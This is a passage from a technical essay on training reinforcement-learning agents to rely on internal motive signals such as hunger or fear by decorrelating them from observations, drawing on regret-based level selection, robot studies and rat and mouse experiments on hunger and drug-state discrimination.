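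| Order of training | People who used the full rule at the end | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions rise from none to half of the trials | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Exceptions stay at a quarter | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions fall from half to none | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Late exceptions worked best, although nearly everyone in that group was following the simple rule early on. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that a network stops representing other features once one feature is sufficient, and a feature that produces almost no internal activity produces almost no learning signal. A concentrated run of exceptions helps restore the neglected features. In support of this, people who had first practiced a task that encouraged simple rules benefited more from the late exceptions.

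The experiment doesn't fully separate order from recency, because the test came straight after training and the late-exception group had just seen many exceptions. The task also differs from the junction because no single feature sorts all the insects, whereas the motive alone is enough to choose every turn correctly. An agent that learns to read its motive from the start has nothing more complicated to learn later. The result still suggests that a designer who adds conflict cases late should add many, since half of the trials in the last block were exceptions.

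### Letting an adversary choose the training levels

A designer can set the share of conflict cases in advance or use a program, called an adversary, to find levels on which the current policy does badly. The adversary usually selects levels with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on a level. The agent then trains on the selected levels.

At the junction, a policy that follows the lamp has a regret of 1 when the lamp is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the adversary selects conflict cases. If it selected only those, the lamp would always be wrong, and the agent could do well by going the opposite way from the one it indicates. The adversary would then select levels in which the lamp is right. An equal mix of the two kinds of level gives any policy that uses only the lamp an average regret of 0.5. Only a policy that reads the motive has no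 regret on either kind. The adversary can therefore arrive at the same distribution as independent sampling, even if the designer doesn't know that the lamp is a problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem shows why this helps. The aim of training is now to make the worst-case expected regret as small as possible:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G is the policy's expected regret on it. Suppose training finds a policy within ε of this minimum. Then its return is within ε of the best possible on every distribution of those levels, including the one after deployment. The proof takes three steps:

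1. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal on all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution.
3. Expected regret after deployment is the shortfall from the best possible return there, so that shortfall is at most ε.

The guarantee no longer depends on α, the share of conflict cases in the original training data. A lamp-reading policy has a worst-case regret of 1 however rarely the lamp is wrong, so it can't meet the standard for any ε below 1. The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the worst distribution. If the adversary only comes close, a similar guarantee holds with a correspondingly larger error.

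The adversary should maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's return. An adversary that minimizes return can choose levels that no policy could solve, such as a junction without food or water. These levels have no regret, because the agent's return and the best possible return are both 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a return-minimizing adversary in the corner task, about 80% of the levels it chose under most training mixes were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary levels.

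### Regret-based selection against random sampling

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the policy's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest regret. The agent trains only on levels from this store. The other method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a conflict level, but they could produce more conflict levels from those already in the store.

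Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. Another calculated the true maximum with a path-finding program, which is feasible for a small maze but not for most realistic tasks.

In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behavior when 1% of levels were conflict levels, whereas random sampling needed about 10%. Some worked at even lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. Level replay with the estimated maximum was the least robust regret-based method overall, but it still did better than random sampling in most conditions. Regret-based training took about twice as long as training with random sampling (80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese tasks) because the agent has to play extra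 levels to estimate regret.

The methods failed in several ways:

- **The adversary never meets a conflict level.** Each method except ACCEL with the exact maximum had a share below which it failed. With no conflict levels in the mix, ACCEL failed too unless its edits could create them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an edit move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL worked even when the original mix contained no conflict levels.
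- **The regret estimate is wrong.** In the keys task, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than random sampling. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated maximum was too low and those levels seemed to have little regret.
- **The policy has blind spots.** Some trained mice found the cheese in most positions but not in others.

A faulty regret estimate could make the adversary discard conflict cases the agent needs. Suppose an agent always follows the lamp and meets a conflict case. It earns 0 every time, so its highest return there is 0, and so is its estimated regret. The adversary would then discard the case, unless random exploration had once taken the agent the other way. A designer who knows the reward for every motive can avoid this by calculating the maximum return directly, which is easy at the junction but much harder for a robot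 that manages several drives over a long episode.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose some added levels put food behind one of two identical doors and give the agent one try. If the adversary picks the door at random, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5, so the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is 0.5. A policy that obeys its motive in only half of the conflict cases at the junction then meets the standard, because its regret there is also 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to their theorem and point to a refinement of the method that could address it.

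Conflict levels should be easier to create for motives than for mazes. Drawing new weights for a preference vector, or changing a drive's starting charge, is equivalent to moving the cheese in a maze. An emotion value computed from the current observation cannot be changed independently of that observation, so an adversary would have no conflict cases to find.

All of these methods also require the correct reward in conflict cases. Armstrong and colleagues explored an alternative in which their agent watched 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins but received no reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. This approach could help when a designer hasn't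 decided what a fearful robot should do in an unfamiliar scene. For a drive, the homeostatic formula already supplies the reward.

### When the natural correlation returns

A designer may want to train an agent on artificial conflict cases first and realistic data afterwards. The agent's reliance on the motive may fade if its network keeps training on data in which the observation again predicts the motive. Freezing the network after the first stage prevents this, but the policy may still respond badly to unfamiliar scenes.

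Park and colleagues tested this with their image classifiers. They first trained networks on photographs whose textures matched the object only 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes, and then continued training them on photographs with highly predictive textures. The table shows how the networks classified photographs in which the texture did not match the object.

| Further training with predictive textures | Chose the object's class | Chose the texture's class |
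|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 pass through the data | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 48 passes | 0% | 100% |

A single pass removed most of the benefit, and Park and colleagues warn against treating decorrelation as a "one-time inoculation". More of the benefit lasted in their simpler tasks. With handwritten digits, one small network still identified 63% of conflicting images after a pass with predictive textures if the textures had matched 25% of the time earlier in training, compared with 3% if they had always matched. For a different kind of network, the figures were 95% and 48%.

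The classifiers in the table improved a lot by switching to texture, because they had recognized fewer than a third of the objects before the textures became predictive. But a policy that already chooses every turn correctly from its motive gains no reward by switching to the lamp. That may be why Xie and Alanwar's robot policy, which could already use instructions, kept following them after training with coloured squares. However, switching can increase reward if the motive input is noisy. When a hunger sensor is wrong 5% of the time and the lamp is always right, the lamp predicts the correct turn more accurately in realistic data.

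Learners may abandon a full rule for a simpler one even without an incentive to switch. In Rubruck and colleagues' experiment, the full rule remained correct for every insect after the exceptions disappeared, so nobody gained by abandoning it. Yet when exceptions became rarer from block to block, only 65.5% of the people who used the full rule in one block still used it in the next, compared with 94.8% when exceptions became more common. The networks trained with declining exceptions also mostly ended up with the simple rule.

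Results for language models are more mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data with a misleading pattern at a level of either 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and the best method depended on the task and the kind of pattern.

If an agent will keep learning from realistic data, the safest approach is to keep some conflict cases in that data and repeat the swap test during training. The coin and maze results suggest starting with a share of 1 to 10%, but the right share for a hunger level could be quite different. A regret-based adversary could in principle raise the share again whenever the agent began to ignore its motive, as long as the adversary still had conflict cases in its store or could create new ones through its edits.

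## What happened when animals had only hunger or thirst to go by?

The junction with food on the left and water on the right is close to a real experiment, except that the real one had no lamp. In the 1930s, psychologists trained rats in mazes that looked the same every day. They rewarded one turn when the rats were hungry and a different turn when the rats were thirsty. Nothing in the maze predicted the motive, so a rat that ignored its hunger and thirst could only guess.

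### The same maze, hungry or thirsty

Clark Hull published one such experiment in 1933. In *Motivation and Learning*, Leeper (1935) reported seven more, most of them in mazes. The rats had to take one route under one motive and a different route under another, and the motives alternated irregularly from day to day.

The results mattered to a dispute about learning. In the dominant theories of the time, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, learning strengthens connections between a stimulus and a response. An animal should then make the same turn every day in a maze that looks the same every day, unless hunger and thirst also count as stimuli. Hull called them "internal stimuli" in his title.

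*Effects of raising rats on a liquid or solid diet* (Thompson and Leonard, 1969) used the same design in a T-shaped maze. Each rat went 22 hours without food on ten days and 22 hours without water on ten others, in a partly random order. On hungry days a left turn led to dry pellets, and on thirsty days a right turn led to water. Each day, the rat ran until it had made five correct choices.

The first run of each day matters most, because after it the rat knows from its reward which way to go. On the last two thirsty days and the last two hungry days, the 20 normally raised rats made no mistakes on the first run when thirsty and 5% when hungry. Twenty days of training, with 50 rewarded turns in each direction, had been enough for nearly perfect choices.

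### One drive can stand in for the other

Those choices don't show that the rats used both drives. The rats were either hungry or thirsty on each training day, so a rat that noticed only one drive could still choose correctly every time. For example, it could turn left when hungry and right otherwise.

Thompson and Leonard then tested the rats after 60 hours without food or water, with both available in the maze. All 20 turned toward the food five times in a row. Either a rule that uses only hunger or a preference for food could produce this result. Thompson and Leonard favored the second explanation. Rats spend more time eating than drinking, so eating might have become the stronger incentive over their lives.

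To check this, the researchers raised other rats on a liquid food called Metrecal. In 50 test runs, ten of these rats turned toward food 28 times and toward water 22 times. The comparison is rough because nine of the original 21 rats had died, the survivors had gone back to dry food for the last 12 days, and the researchers left out two that might not have learned the task. But these rats had also had fewer rewarded turns toward water, which should have made them turn toward food more often, so their diet probably made a difference.

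An artificial agent with separate hunger and thirst inputs could take the same shortcut. If it is always either hungry or thirsty in training, but never both, it can earn full reward by relying on one input, as it could with the lamp, and ignoring the other. To prevent this, the designer needs to include episodes in which both drives are high or both are low, with rewards that depend on the level of each. The designer should also run the swap test on each drive separately.

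### Thirsty rats are also hungry

Experimenters can't easily create every combination of hunger and thirst in real animals. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, measured how much 12 rats ate and drank during 21-hour periods without food, without water, or with both available. Without food, the rats drank only 41% as much water as usual. Without water, they ate only 57% as much food. Depriving the rats of one therefore also left them short of the other.

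The missing food may not show until the rat gets a drink. After each 21-hour period, Verplanck and Hayes recorded how much the rats ate in one hour:

| Available during the previous 21 hours | Food eaten when offered only food | Food eaten when offered food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 2.5 g | 3.6 g |
| Food only | 1.1 g | 5.6 g |
| Water only | 7.0 g | 8.7 g |

The rats in the second row had been deprived of water. When they were offered only dry food, they ate less than undeprived rats, and an observer might have concluded that they weren't hungry. When they were also given water, they ate about 50% more than the undeprived rats. Verplanck and Hayes wrote, loosely, that "thirsty rats are hungry rats and vice versa."

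The same experiment offers another explanation for Thompson and Leonard's final test. Rats deprived of both food and water drank 4.2 g when offered only water, not reliably more than the 3.2 g drunk by rats deprived of neither. Rats deprived only of water drank 14.0 g. A rat deprived of both may hardly act thirsty until it has eaten, so it would choose food first. But Thompson and Leonard's rats had been deprived for almost three times as long, so the comparison is only suggestive.

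A designer can start a simulated agent with any combination of energy and water levels. But if the simulated body links the two, for example because digestion uses up water, the agent's drives would be correlated in the recorded experience even if the starting levels were independent.

### Telling a full stomach from an empty one

A more recent task avoids the link with thirst by using two levels of hunger. Suarez, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Gut vagal sensory signaling regulates hippocampus function through multi-order pathways*, trained rats on some days after 24 hours without food and on other days without depriving them of food. Eleven rats received pellets only on days when they were hungry, and another 16 only on days when they were not. The researchers counted how often each rat checked the food cup in the last minute of the session, before any pellets arrived.

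Training consisted of six blocks of eight trials. The rats that got food when hungry were checking the cup more on the correct days by the second block, and those that got food when full were doing so by the third. The second group is the important control, because wanting food could make hungry rats check the cup more often but can't explain why rats learned to check it more when they were full.

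Head, Jewett and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Oxytocin on Hunger Discrimination*, set a harder standard. Their rats had to press one lever after 22 hours without food and another after 2 hours. At least 80% of a rat's presses had to be on the correct lever, both before the first pellet and over the whole session, on eight out of ten consecutive days. The rats took an average of 90 sessions to reach this level. Suarez and colleagues looked for a difference in group averages rather than reliable performance by each animal, so the 90 sessions don't show that these rats learned more slowly than the rats in that study.

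In both tasks, the order of the days could reveal the correct answer. If hungry and full days simply alternated, a rat could remember yesterday and do the opposite, without noticing its hunger. Researchers therefore use irregular schedules, but most of these still make the next day partly predictable. The table shows how often "the opposite of yesterday" would be correct, assuming the experimenter tosses a coin wherever the schedule leaves a choice.

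| Order of days | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 100% |
| Pairs with one day of each kind, in random order (Thompson and Leonard) | 75% |
| Random, but never more than two of a kind in a row (Head and colleagues) | 67% |
| Coin toss every day | 50% |

Thompson and Leonard's rats made far fewer mistakes than the 25% this rule would produce on average. Head and colleagues' schedule provides a weaker check. A rat following the rule would be right on at least eight days in about one in six ten-day stretches, so it could well reach the required standard by luck over 90 sessions.

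Better evidence comes from changing the rat's internal state without changing its feeding schedule. Head and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Corwin and colleagues, who trained rats to tell 22 hours without food from 3 hours. When hungry rats received an injection of CCK, a hormone that the gut releases during a meal, they behaved much as they did after eating. Neither the feeding schedule nor the memory of a recent meal could explain this. The experiment is close to a swap test, because the injection changed the internal signal while the lever box looked the same.

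Head and colleagues did the same with oxytocin, another hormone that makes rats eat less. It didn't shift the rats toward the "recently fed" lever, even at doses that had reduced eating in other tests. They concluded that oxytocin helps end a meal but doesn't reduce hunger beforehand. So a change in how much an animal eats doesn't by itself show that its hunger has changed.

It is less clear what the rats were sensing. In 12 of their trained rats, Suarez and colleagues cut the branches of the vagus nerve that connect the gut to the brain. These rats still distinguished hungry days from full ones as accurately as rats given a sham operation. Other signals, such as hormones in the blood, must have been enough. The time since the last meal may also contribute. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, a review of research on human hunger, treats it as a cue separate from bodily sensations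 and suggests that people learn the meaning of both in childhood.

### A drug as the only cue

Experimenters can also produce an internal state with a drug, which makes it easier to control than hunger. In *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior*, Puaud, Joshi and colleagues (2025) injected rats with either a drug or an inactive solution 20 minutes before each session. One lever gave food on drug days and the other gave food on inactive-solution days. One group received pentylenetetrazol, which acts on the brain and produces a state resembling anxiety. Another received isoproterenol, which acts on the body and speeds up the heart. A third group received no drug and instead had a light above the correct lever.

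The rats had 44 daily sessions. Each began with an unrewarded period of 15 to 45 seconds, so that the researchers could see which lever the rat chose before it could tell from the food which was correct. By the end, the rats trained with pentylenetetrazol chose as accurately as those trained with the light. In at least eight sessions out of ten, the first lever they pressed ten times in a row was the correct one.

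The isoproterenol group became an unplanned control. The researchers stopped the drug after 18 sessions because they suspected a side effect in one rat. The remaining rats continued without any cue, and their accuracy fell to chance. If they had been using the order of the days, their accuracy should have stayed above chance.

These results are closer to the case of an emotion value than the hunger experiments are. In earlier work, rats trained with pentylenetetrazol also responded to the stress of a social defeat as if they had received the drug. So the drug can put a rat into a fear-like state when no threat is present, but a designer can't do the same with a fear value that the agent computes from its observation. As with sampling, the drawback is that the state no longer indicates danger, and the rat learns to treat it as a signal to press a particular lever.

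An internal state can evidently guide behavior as well as a light when it's the only cue available. The comparison with the light doesn't show which cue a rat would prefer, because each group had only one useful cue. No rat was tested with the light indicating one lever and its internal state indicating the other. The experiment leaves open the question about the lamp, which is whether an internal state would have any influence after training with both cues.

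Puaud and colleagues also compared the trained rats with untrained ones given the same drug. A marker of changes in nerve cells increased in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in awareness of the body, only in rats that had used the drug state to choose a lever. Something similar happens with hunger and thirst in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *Motivational states activate distinct hippocampal representations to guide goal-directed behaviors* reports that these drives influenced hippocampal activity most when rats needed them to choose between remembered actions in the same place. The same cells were relatively unaffected when the rats foraged at random and the drives made no difference to the task. The hippocampus also seems necessary for the hunger task, since rats with damage to it are worse at distinguishing levels of food deprivation, according to the review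 *The Cognitive Control of Eating and Body Weight*.

### Hunger without an empty stomach

Withholding food changes an animal's blood, stomach, energy and thirst at once. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) avoided these changes by stimulating AgRP neurons, which become active when an animal lacks food and make it seek food. They called the result "virtual hunger".

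Eleven mice first learned that one tone meant food at one port and another tone meant water at a second port. They had five seconds to poke the correct port. After a night without food, they completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they completed 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials.

The researchers then took five mice that had free access to food and water and gave them a drug that activated only their AgRP neurons, which had been genetically modified to respond to it. The mice completed 21.9% of food trials after a saline injection and 64.8% after the drug, nearly as many as genuinely hungry mice. The drug also made dopamine neurons, which help drive motivation and learning, respond about twice as strongly to the food tone. Their response to the water tone didn't change significantly.

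This is the nearest animal equivalent to overwriting an agent's hunger input while leaving its battery alone. It also separates hunger from thirst, which deprivation can't do. But the mice had an easier problem than the rats in the T-maze. The tone indicated which port was correct, so hunger only had to affect whether the mice responded. The experiment didn't test whether virtual hunger could make a mouse turn left in a maze where it would otherwise turn right.

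Virtual hunger can also teach an animal something false. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers stimulated the same neurons in well-fed mice and switched the stimulation off while the mice were in a particular place. That place had no food during training, but when the mice later had tasty food both there and in another place, they ate more there. The fall in the hunger signal was apparently enough for learning. A homeostatic reward would similarly credit an agent for any fall in its drive, whether or not it had eaten.

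### Finding out what food is worth when full

Changing an animal's hunger doesn't always change what it does. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson showed that when a hungry rat learns to press a lever for a new food and is then fed until it is full, it often keeps pressing as much as before, unless it has already eaten that food while full. They delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't discover its lower value then. Learning how much a food is worth in each state is called incentive learning.

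*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review that draws on Balleine and Dickinson, describes the wider theory. Animals choose actions according to the current value of the results, but when the link between an action and its result is very stable, the action can become a habit that depends less on that value.

Incentive learning suggests that an artificial agent's training should cover the full range of its motive variables. An agent that has never eaten when full may go on eating when the designer sets its hunger to 0, even if it uses its hunger input correctly within the range it was trained on. The designer can fill this gap by relabelling recorded meals, whereas a rat has to eat the food when full.

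Rats can also keep responding when full to cues they learned about while hungry. *Translational Perspectives on Binge-Eating*, a review of animal experiments, describes how Henry Weingarten gave hungry rats a signal before each meal in the 1980s. The signal later made them start eating sooner even when they were full. Petrovich and colleagues extended the task and found that such cues also made rats eat more. In *The Role of the Rodent Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex*, normal rats responded to a food cue about as much after a full day of free food as when hungry, with no statistically significant difference.

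As in the lamp example, the rats followed the signal. In training, the signal always came with hunger, so they never had a reason to check whether they were hungry before responding. The rats in the deprivation tasks did have a reason, because the correct behavior in the same box differed from day to day. The tasks differ in too many other ways to treat this as a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect from the reward gap.

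### From rats to artificial agents

The experimenters' controls are easier to apply to artificial agents than the animals' learning rates are. An agent that remembers its rewards must also be tested only on its first choice, before any reward arrives, since one reward may be enough for it to infer its motive. A reversed group like Suarez and colleagues' would be useful too. With some drives, a meal earns far more reward when hunger is high, so an agent might learn faster on hungry episodes just because the rewards are larger. Training a second agent for which high hunger is the signal *not* to act would separate the effect of reward size from the agent's use of the hunger input.

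A designer can infer very little about how many episodes an agent will need from the 20, 44 or 90 days that rats needed. Thompson and Leonard's rats learned with 100 rewarded turns, while the simulated mice that kept running to the corner of their maze had 200 million steps of training. The rats could already see, walk and recognize food, and they had been hungry and thirsty before. A newly initialized network has to learn all of this. Real hunger also affects much of the body, so it may be harder to overlook than a single input.

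The rats with a cut vagus nerve suggest another difference between animals and agents. Hunger reaches an animal's brain by several routes, so blocking one may change nothing, and an experimenter can't be sure that all of them are blocked. An agent's designer can overwrite its single hunger input and know that the signal has changed completely, as long as the agent can't also see a battery gauge. But if the sensor behind that input fails, the agent has no other way to detect hunger.

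## What does decorrelation cost in realism and sample efficiency?

Thompson and Leonard's rats had one maze and two motives, so they had only two combinations to learn. An artificial agent can face far more. Suppose it meets 1,000 kinds of situation and its hunger has 10 levels. Independent sampling pairs every situation with every level, which makes 10,000 combinations. In natural data, each situation might occur with only two levels, which makes 2,000. Over 100,000 training episodes, the agent would average 50 attempts at each combination it will meet later if it trained on natural data, but only 10 with independent sampling. A second drive with 10 levels would raise the number of combinations under independent sampling to 100,000, leaving an average of one attempt at each.

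Relabelling can fill in many of these pairs without new episodes. An imitation learner also needs a correct action for each new pair, and generated labels can be wrong, as some of CAST's were.

### Covering fewer pairs

A policy that learned each pair of situation and hunger level separately would have to visit all 10,000 pairs, but a neural network usually generalizes from some pairs to others. Suppose the agent should eat when its hunger is above a threshold that depends on the situation. Trying four well-chosen levels out of the ten is then enough to find the threshold in each situation, so 4,000 pairs would be enough.

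In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied a similar saving for factors in a robot's surroundings, such as object type and table height. With N factors and k values of each, covering every combination takes on the order of kᴺ changes to the scene, while covering every value at least once takes about kN. For five factors with ten values each, this is about 100,000 changes compared with about 50.

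On a real robot, a policy trained with one of these lower-effort designs succeeded in 59 of 90 unfamiliar combinations. With the same number of demonstrations but no deliberate variation, it succeeded in 22. This result depended heavily on earlier training with a large set of older robot recordings, without which the policy succeeded in only 28. A new network with a hunger input has no such recordings to train on.

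The designs that need the least data can also leave motives correlated with observations. The table shows three of Gao and colleagues' designs, and full coverage, applied to 10 situations and 10 hunger levels.

| Design | Pairs covered | Hunger levels in each situation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: change both at once | 10 | 1 |
| L: vary one while the other stays at a base value | 19 | 10 in the base situation, 1 in the rest |
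| Stair: change them in turn | 19 | 2 in nearly all |
| Complete | 100 | 10 |

The diagonal covers every situation and every hunger level, but the situation predicts the hunger level perfectly. The L has the same fault everywhere except in its base situation. The stair gives most situations two adjacent levels, for which the best action is often the same. For a drive, it would be better to pair every situation with one low level and one high level. With 1,000 situations, this takes 2,000 pairs, no more than the natural data in the first example. The agent then has to generalize to the levels in between, and a designer should test whether it does.

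In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained six robot policies on data that tied pairs of instruction words together, such as a color and a verb, then separated the pairs to see which word the policies followed. The policies usually followed the color, while verbs and sizes had the least influence. The researchers therefore put more of the budget into adding variety for the words that policies tended to neglect.

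In one real task, a robot had to pick up a bun of a given color from a given place, with 16 possible instructions. Qi and colleagues' design succeeded in 54.2% of trials with 100 demonstrations, while random coverage reached 47.9% and the L design 37.5% with 200 each. With 100 demonstrations, the new design also beat complete coverage, which had only about six demonstrations per instruction. But in a simulated task that varied verbs and sizes, the new design reached 51% and random coverage 68%. These experiments varied instructions, but the same approach would be worth trying on a hunger level that a policy tends to overlook.

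### One policy for many motives

Training one policy for every motive might also take longer than training for a single motive. In theory the extra cost can be small. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, worked out how much data a learner needs to produce a nearly optimal policy for every preference vector. Apart from some logarithmic terms, the number of samples grows as

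(S A H³ / ε²) × min{S, log(em)}

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the effective length of the task, ε the permitted error and m the number of objectives. (The e is the base of natural logarithms.) For one fixed reward, the last factor is absent. It is 2.6 for 5 objectives and 5.6 for 100, and it never exceeds the number of states. These figures describe how the requirement grows and aren't exact multipliers.

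Decorrelation takes few extra samples because the learner has to learn only once how the world responds to its actions, and can then calculate a policy for any weights. Wang assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. Wang also counts only samples, so the result can't be used to estimate how long a neural network needs to learn all those policies.

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, had earlier found an algorithm whose data requirement grows in proportion to the number of objectives, again only until that number reaches the number of states. They also remark that preferences drawn from a fixed distribution are no harder than a single objective, because the learner can predict what it will have to optimize. But a policy that optimizes for the predicted preference, whatever the actual one, ignores its motive, which is what decorrelation is meant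 to prevent.

Measurements on robots are encouraging so far. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to trade off following commands, staying stable and saving energy. They compared one policy that received randomly drawn preference vectors with specialist policies that each had a fixed preference. The table shows how long each took to learn to stay upright for a full episode in simulation.

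| Policy | Training steps |
|---|---|
| One policy for all preferences | 550–650 |
| Specialist in following commands | 400–500 |
| Balanced specialist | 600–700 |
| Specialist in saving energy | 1,700–1,900 |

Training just these three specialists would take 2,700 to 3,100 steps. The single policy also scored better than the matching specialists on following commands and saving energy, though the stability specialist was more stable (−1.916 against −2.245, where higher is better). Staying upright is an early milestone, so the table doesn't show when the policy learned all its trade-offs. Mousa and colleagues also added a small reward for acting differently under different preferences, so the result isn't due to random draws alone.

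*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, likewise found that preference vectors did not hinder learning when both kinds of policy trained for 10,000 epochs. Training language models separately takes a lot of compute because, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out, each preference vector needs its own run.

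Training on varied goals can even speed up learning. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained on random goals partly overcame the difficulty of rare rewards, while agents trained only on one distant goal struggled. The easy goals presumably taught the first agent to move around.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents in the survival game Craftax for a billion steps on goal sets of different sizes. The average success of PPO, which learned only from the goal it was pursuing, fell steadily as the set grew. The average success of their own method, which updates every goal after every step, leveled off beyond about 150 goals. But some goals of medium difficulty, such as making a stone pickaxe, became easier with a larger set, apparently because other goals served as stepping stones.

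This is probably less of a problem for preference vectors than for goals, because nearly every step earns some reward. Drives fall somewhere in between, since an agent that rarely finds food learns little about any level of hunger.

### Pairs that can't occur

Some of the 10,000 pairs are unusual, such as a drained robot beside its charger, and others are impossible, such as starvation straight after a large meal. Lee and colleagues describe an agent's internal state as having its own dynamics but also responding to selected outside influences, as body temperature responds to the weather through the skin. Some correlations between the body and the world are therefore part of how a drive works.

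If only 3,000 of the pairs can occur, 70% of uniformly sampled episodes cover situations that never arise in deployment, and the network must use some of its capacity to fit them. Useless targets hurt performance in the full version of Craftax, where Matthews and colleagues found that every method did significantly worse when the goals included ones that no agent had yet achieved. In a simpler version with 136 goals, this made little difference. An unreachable goal gives no reward, so it probably wastes more training than an impossible hunger level, which still gives the agent something to learn from.

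Training on impossible pairs can also teach a policy something false. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of simulator settings can make a policy ignore differences that matter. Similarly, if hunger jumped to a random level after every meal, the agent could never learn how long a meal keeps it full, which it needs to know to plan the next one.

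The obvious remedy is to leave these pairs out. *PIN-WM* (2025), a study of robots that push objects, does this in simulated physics by varying conditions only in ways that physical laws allow. For hunger, a designer could simulate the body for a while before each episode, or reject any combination that breaks a rule.

Leaving out "impossible" pairs of motive and observation restores some of the correlation between them. If an agent that has just eaten can have only the lowest three of ten hunger levels, the uncertainty about its hunger given that scene falls from 3.3 bits to 1.6. This does no harm if the other levels never occur in that scene, but they will occur if a person can set the hunger by hand or the sensor can fail. A designer who wants a control that works everywhere has to train on the "impossible" pairs too.

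### Performance lost under natural conditions

Nobody seems to have measured how much performance an agent with a drive loses in its natural environment after decorrelated training. The closest evidence comes from domain randomization, which varies a simulator's physics, such as friction and mass, so that a policy will also work on a real robot.

Varying the physics too widely during training can make a policy overcautious. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot tracked its forward speed with an error of 0.201 m/s after training with moderate variation, 0.265 m/s after wide variation, and 0.345 m/s after narrow variation.

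*GzDRL* (2026) compared policies for a drone that balances a pole. The policy trained with varied physics averaged 398 points during training, and the one trained with fixed physics averaged 428. When tested with varied physics, the first scored 643 and the second 440. The training scores come from different conditions, so they don't show how much the first policy would have lost under fixed physics.

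Decorrelation sometimes causes no loss. The bicycle robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) rode slightly more slowly in simulation when researchers removed all variation from both training and testing. Policies trained without variation fell over immediately on the physical robot.

The comparison with motives is imperfect because a motive variable is already an input to the policy, whereas a robot usually can't observe its exact friction or mass. The robot therefore needs one behavior that is safe across their possible values. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), a common remedy is to give the policy the hidden values so that it can adapt. A policy that reads its motive variable doesn't have to compromise in this way, but the same network still has to learn more behaviors.

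Experiments on balancing image data measure the loss more directly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used photographs of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Giving more weight to suspected mismatches raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered it by one to two points on the groups with matching backgrounds. If every mismatch gained as much as the worst group and every match lost 1.5 points, balancing would improve overall accuracy only if mismatches made up more than 6% of the photographs seen in deployment. These results come from a single run on one dataset. Balancing may also be worthwhile at a much lower percentage for an agent whose rare mistakes are disastrous.

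### When fear is evidence

Sampling emotion values independently can be harmful as well as wasteful. Suppose a hidden predator is present 10% of the time. A sensor that the policy can't read directly turns on the agent's fear in 90% of cases with a predator and 10% of cases without one. Fleeing always works and gives a reward of −1. Staying gives a reward of −5 if there is a predator and 0 otherwise.

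Fear is on in 18% of cases (9% with a predator and 9% without), so a frightened agent faces a predator half the time. It would lose 2.5 on average by staying, so it should flee. A calm agent faces a predator only 1.2% of the time and should stay. The designer could instead keep fear on in 18% of cases but draw it independently of whether a predator is present.

| Policy | Average loss with natural data | Average loss with fear drawn independently |
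|---|---|---|
| Flee when afraid | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Never flee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always flee | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With independent draws, fear predicts nothing and the best policy is never to flee, so training would discourage the agent from responding to fear. In the natural environment, that policy loses 0.50, more than twice what fleeing when afraid would lose.

Hunger at the junction doesn't have this problem because it determines how much the agent gains from food, so a random hunger level still changes the right action. Fear in this example doesn't change the penalty for fleeing or for being captured. It is useful only as evidence about something the agent can't see. Independent sampling therefore forces a policy to rely on motives that change what is rewarded, but removes its reliance on emotions that matter as evidence.

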